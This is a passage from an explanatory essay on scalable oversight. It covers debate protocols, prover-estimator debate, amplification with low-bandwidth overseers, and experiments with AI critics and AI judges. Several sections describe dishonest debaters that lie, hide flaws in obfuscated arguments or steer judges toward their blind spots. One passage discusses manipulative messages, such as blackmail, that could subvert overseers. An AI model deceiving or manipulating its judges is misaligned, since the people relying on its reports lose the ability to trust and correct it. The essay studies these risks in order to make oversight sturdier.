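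The optimists' best reply is that trained models seem to behave well in practice. The commenter on *A case for AI alignment being difficult* observes that RLHF aligns a model's output reasonably well with the intended values, even on examples the model is very unlikely to have met in training, though it often makes models overzealous. Belrose treats generalisation as the only open question, since developers can already steer a model well on cases like those in training, and she thinks the evidence from language models favours good generalisation to unfamiliar areas. This evidence counts against the idea that a model can easily know human values without acting on them. It is weaker for capable systems in situations where serving people differs from pleasing them, because overseers are then less able to tell whether the model has generalised well.

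Developers can also start teaching a model to act on its knowledge of human values earlier, during pretraining. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* trained models on internet text along with scores for how well each piece matched human preferences. The models learned what high-scoring and low-scoring text look like, so developers could then ask for the high-scoring kind. Their output matched people's preferences more often than that of models trained on preferences only after pretraining, which is the usual practice. They also better resisted deliberate attempts to provoke bad output.

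With this method, the pointer is a label that the model has seen throughout its training, which may make it more reliable than one found by a few thousand comparisons at the end. But one person reading continuously at 250 words a minute would need about 170,000 years to get through 30 trillion tokens, so an automatic scorer has to assign nearly all of the labels. People can check only a tiny sample of them, and the model will learn the scorer's systematic mistakes.

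## Debate, decomposition and AI assistance

A judge who can't check a long piece of work may still be able to check one line of it. If AI systems could reliably find the line that decides whether the work is right, the judge would need to read very little. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed getting this help by making two systems compete.

In the game Irving and colleagues propose, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train the systems by having them play many such debates. The approach depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as an empirical question.

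### Narrowing a dispute to one pixel

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see a photograph of a cat but the judge can't. Alice says it shows a cat and Bob says it shows a dog. They can draw rectangles on a blank canvas that the judge sees, and each may reveal one pixel of the photograph during the whole debate.

1. Alice draws a small, thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye.
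2. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it.
3. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green.
4. Bob insists that the top is green. Alice reveals a pixel there, which is black, and wins.

A photograph of a million pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, can hold 24 million bits, and the judge has seen 24 of them. The judge can't check the other claims directly. But if Alice had lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could have revealed that pixel and won, so the fact that he didn't is evidence that she told the truth. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie successfully when both debaters knew how to play.

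The same narrowing works for long calculations. Suppose Alice claims that there are 173 prime numbers below 1,024, when there are really 172. She must also say how many are below 512. If she correctly says 97, her total implies 76 in the upper half. There are only 75, so Bob challenges that half, and Alice has to divide it in the same way. After ten halvings, the dispute is about a single number that Alice counts as prime and Bob doesn't. The judge only has to add up Alice's figures at each step and test that number. For $2^{100}$ numbers, far too many for anyone to list, 100 halvings would be enough.

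Debates can be short because they follow only one line of argument. The full case for an answer may contain a huge number of points and counterpoints, but the judge sees only the ones the debaters consider decisive.

### What the judge has to read

Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a debate can settle any question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In the proof, a fast procedure $H$ stands in for the judge, and Alice's answer to a question $q$ is right if

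$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

This means that Alice has an opening statement $x_0$ such that, whatever Bob replies ($x_1$), she has a further statement $x_2$, and so on until $H$ decides in her favour. Without an opponent, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a proof that is quick to check.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits the judge has to read. In their simplest protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step of a calculation and Bob points to a step that he says is wrong. For a calculation of $s$ steps, Bob's pointer takes $\log_2 s$ bits. The judge then reads Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it, so the total is at most

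$$\log_2 s + 3 \text{ bits}$$

If the procedure for checking the debate has a million steps, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits. The paper also proves that if an answer depends on every bit of an input of $n$ bits, the judge must read at least $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 20 for a million-bit input. It concludes that around 20 bits are enough for such an input, however complex the problem is. That is too strong, because the number guaranteed to be enough also depends on the size of the checking procedure. If that procedure has $10^{18}$ steps, the number is 63 bits, which is still very few.

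These results allow the debaters unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest debater, who can beat an opponent with unlimited computing power using only slightly more computation than the task itself takes. The paper's protocols also cover tasks in which some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. The debaters predict what people would say at these steps, and the judge asks real people only about the step in dispute. If people's answers are consistent, the number of human judgements needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

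People disagree, so the paper also covers judgements that vary at random. In its example, an AI debater reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study for a methodological flaw and estimates that three quarters of people would agree about the flaw. If the other debater objects, a group of raters looks at the study, and the first debater wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

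The number of judgements is now proportional to $K^2$, where $K$ measures how sensitive the final answer is to errors in the individual judgements. If each judgement's probability is off by at most 1 per cent, the final answer's probability is off by at most $K$ per cent. For some tasks $K$ is as large as the number of steps, and the protocol then saves nothing. Even when $K = 1$, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it tests a probability to within one part in 600. A computer-checked version of the proof has different constants, and a practical system could accept a rougher test. In these theorems, a "constant" number of judgements doesn't grow with the task, but it can still be large.

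Classical results show that a weak verifier can check a single powerful system, but these results can fail to hold when the computation depends on human judgement. This is one reason for using two debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that need only one system even in this setting.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The doubly-efficient protocol requires one debater to write out a complete argument that a person could, in principle, check in full. Debates that break a claim into parts and examine only one part avoid this work, but a dishonest debater can exploit them.

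Suppose Alice claims in a debate with Bob that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a quick test and see that she is wrong. Alice then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these ten claims must be false, but Bob would have to factor the number to find out which, and that may be infeasible. If he challenges the wrong range, he loses, even though both debaters know that Alice's argument has a flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also arisen unintentionally in experiments.

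In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her claim into parts, but Bob now only estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part until a human judges the last small question. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has the direction right and loses if she has it wrong.

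If the smaller factor is equally likely to be in any of the ten ranges, Bob can say that each range has a 90 per cent chance of not containing it, but that exactly one does, so Alice's overall claim is false. If Alice picks a range and says that 90 per cent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, which averages to zero. Bob no longer needs to find the flaw, because Alice can gain on average only if she knows more than he does about where it is.

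The main theorem has two parts. First, an honest Alice can win if she can answer every question in her own argument and the argument is stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. If each of the 40 has a 25 per cent chance of being wrong, it could be certain that ten of them are wrong, which would remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If Alice splits a proof directly into 1,000 steps that must all be right, $\rho$ is 1,000, because one step could certainly be wrong even though each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong.

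Second, an honest Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from winning even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs on the side of caution, since it may reject a correct but unstable argument. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and a version dated July 2026 corrects the error.

A person answers only one small question per debate, but the guarantee can require a lot of computation. With $\rho = 4$ and six levels of subdivision, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average reward of only $1/4^7$, or about 0.00006, while the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1. To keep a dishonest Alice's extra gains below that average, the theorem allows Bob computation that grows with the square of $4^7$, a factor of about 270 million before other factors are included. This is an upper bound, so trained systems might need much less.

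| Protocol | Debaters | Human judgement | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Unlimited computing power | A judge who can follow the whole debate | Perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The honest one does slightly more work than the task takes | A fixed number of answers, proportional to $K^2$ if they vary | A complete argument that people could check, and debaters who can predict human judgement |
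| Prover-estimator debate | Bob needs a multiple of Alice's computation | One answer per debate | An honest Alice needs a stable argument whose parts she can answer |

All three also need the judge to be reliable on the small questions that remain at the end.

### Computation and information

Debate may seem to break the data processing inequality, since the judge reads 23 bits and comes away with the result of a million-step calculation. But the inequality limits information, and this judge already has the information. Whether a number is prime follows from the number itself, so

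$$H(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = 0$$

before the debate begins. The judge lacks the computation needed to get from the question to the answer, and the debaters supply it.

In the photograph example, the judge does lack data. The debaters have seen the picture, so they can pass some of it on without violating the inequality. But the judge can trust them only because either can reveal a true pixel and neither can fake one. Irving and colleagues point out that a debate can't usefully settle whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

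A person's values can be like the hidden coin. In the running example, five of a person's answers give no information about the sixth, so two AI systems that know only those five can't determine the sixth by debating. If that person is the judge, they can supply the sixth answer themselves, but the missing bit then comes from them rather than the debate.

Debate can still help people apply values they already have. In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. The judge likes the idea of somewhere warm, until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. These facts may change the judge's decision, but the judge already preferred warm weather.

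Better facts also make each verdict more informative. If a debate raises the judge's accuracy from 60 to 90 per cent, the information in a verdict about which answer is right rises 18-fold, from 0.029 to 0.53 bits. But a verdict between two debaters still can't carry more than one bit, so debate can bring the information per judgement closer to its limit without raising the limit.

The theorem on doubly-efficient debate treats much of the specification problem as solved, because it assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement on any question. In practice, they would have to learn this from pretraining or earlier judgements. If both debaters wrongly predict that people won't mind a certain clause in a contract, neither will object to it, and the judge will never see it.

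### When the judge gets the last question wrong

A judge who makes few mistakes on average may still make many in a debate, because a dishonest debater can steer towards the questions the judge gets wrong. Suppose an argument has 1,000 small steps and the judge would misjudge ten of them. If someone picked a step at random, the judge would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. But a debater who knows about any of the ten can try to make it the point in dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave it as an open problem whether debate can work when the judge gets some questions wrong.

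Irving and colleagues worry especially about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds right. They suggest using several judges or choosing judges who test well, although more judges won't help much if they share the bias. The last question in a debate may also be hard to understand. A debate about a proof thousands of pages long might come down to one inference about "free functors", and a judge who doesn't know the term could rely only on the form of the inference.

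Some conclusions rest on several pieces of evidence together rather than on any single step. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate can yet support the safety assessments they describe, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob, the estimator, say how the parts of a claim are related, but the computation in its guarantee grows at least eightfold with each part added at the same level. Ten parts therefore multiply the computation by more than a billion.

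### Narrow inputs as protection

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, has also worked on a method called amplification, in which an overseer breaks a question into smaller ones and passes them to AI assistants or to copies of the overseer. Developers then train a system to do what the team would do, and the overseer uses that system as an assistant in the next round.

How much each overseer sees makes a large difference. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a question and can read as much of the material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer receives only one message from a limited set. This overseer can refer to a long document and pass it on to others, but can't read all of it.

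The restriction is a security measure. Some message, perhaps a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, might turn an overseer against the task, and that overseer could then send the message to others. Even a small risk adds up when a task involves many copies. If each of a million copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of receiving such a message, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will.

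Christiano has speculated that a set of $10^8$ possible inputs (about 27 bits) would probably be safe and a set of $10^{30}$ (about 100 bits) probably unsafe. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the smaller set is large enough to include every two-word phrase, and the larger one every seven-word phrase. At four minutes each, a thousand people could examine all $10^8$ inputs in a little over three years, but nobody could examine all $10^{30}$. The figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound, because a manipulative message needs a certain amount of information and developers can test a small set of inputs much more thoroughly than a large one.

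The drawback is that the overseer can do no more than a lookup table, which developers could build by recording a person's response to each of the $10^8$ inputs. If each response were also one of $10^8$ messages, the table would take up about 330 megabytes. Any task that many copies of this table couldn't do together is also beyond the low-bandwidth overseer.

Showing each overseer only a small piece of the task removes much of what makes a human overseer valuable. A translator who reads a whole passage can use a feel for tone that they couldn't write down as rules. Someone who sees two words at a time can't, so the team would need explicit rules for combining the pieces. Good rules are hard to write. For example, suppose the designers divide "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Answering the second question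 means finding the action that scores best on an approximate description of the user's values, and maximising that kind of proxy is dangerous. A high-bandwidth overseer might notice that the resulting plan was absurd, but with a low-bandwidth overseer the designers have to foresee the problem when they write the rules.

### Experiments with debate and assistance

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two programs that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one.

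| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins if the liar can change its answer | Honest debater wins if the liar must commit to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The third column is the fairer comparison with random pixels, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases. In the last column, the judge compares only the two digits the debaters named, although the honest debater has to beat each of the nine possible lies in separate games. The experiment doesn't show whether competing debaters did better than a single honest assistant choosing all the pixels would have.

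With random pixels, the judge's mistakes were spread over many digits, but in debates the successful lies were mostly claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The liar repeatedly exploited a systematic weakness in the judge.

Most later experiments used language models as both debaters and judges, with some positive signs, according to the paper on prover-estimator debate. Evidence on people who judge with AI help is more mixed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about OpenAI experiments with GPT-4-generation models, describes "critic" models trained to find mistakes in code. The critics missed fewer planted bugs than ordinary ChatGPT did. People asked to tell working programs from faulty ones without running them did better on average with a critic's help, but the difference was not statistically significant.

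In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write solutions that are easy to check. They trained one copy to solve school mathematics problems correctly and another to produce convincing wrong solutions, while a small model learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than it could have. The two copies never replied to each other, so this was not a debate.

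The talk also reports experiments in which researchers trained large models (the students) on labels from smaller ones (the supervisors) that had used up to 10,000 times less computing power in pretraining. On ordinary language tasks, larger students did better even when the supervisor stayed the same. But when the task was to predict which answer people would prefer, larger students did hardly any better, and the students were not much better than their supervisors. If human supervision works the same way, people who train much more capable systems on their own judgements will get only part of those systems' capabilities. The analogy is imperfect, since small models don't make the same mistakes as people.

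### How many human labels an AI judge can save

AI judges can also save human effort by replacing some of the labels. To estimate how often a new model is right, for example, developers can have an AI judge mark a very large number of its answers and have people mark a small sample, which shows how far the AI judge's marks are off. If $\rho$ is now the correlation between the AI judge's marks and people's, the best estimate of this kind needs only a share

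$$1 - \rho^2$$

of the human labels that would otherwise be necessary. Dorner and colleagues have proved a limit on this saving. If the AI judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, it can at most halve the number of human labels.

Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of a set of yes/no questions correctly, and an AI judge answers the same questions and marks the model right whenever they agree. The judge's mark is then wrong exactly when the judge's own answer is wrong.

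| AI judge's own accuracy | Where it makes its mistakes | Human labels needed in place of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Only on questions the model gets right | 556 |
| 90% | Independently of the model's mistakes | 610 |
| 90% | On exactly the questions the model gets wrong | 1,000 |
| 99% | Only on questions the model gets right | 101 |

In the first row, the judge marks 20 per cent of the model's answers wrong, and half of those marks are mistaken. As both systems become more accurate, the best possible saving approaches one half but never reaches it. In the third row, the judge agrees with all the model's answers, so its marks are useless. A more accurate judge can save much more, as in the last row, but nobody has one when the model under evaluation is the best available. The limit applies to estimating a model's average performance and doesn't rule out an AI critic that helps a person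 find a particular mistake.

On questions of taste or culture, the savings may be far below one half. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five AI judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The first three columns of figures show the average correlation between two scores of the same answers. The last column shows the result of applying the formula above to the correlation between an AI judge and a person.

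| What they rated | Two AI judges | Two people | AI judge and person | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 4% |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 6% |
| Task quality (checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 17% |

The savings are small partly because the human scores are noisy. Even a second person's scores would save only about 13 per cent of the labels on the first two measures and 22 per cent on the third. On the first two measures, however, the AI judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Averaging scores from more AI judges brought the result closer to the judges' shared view rather than the human one.
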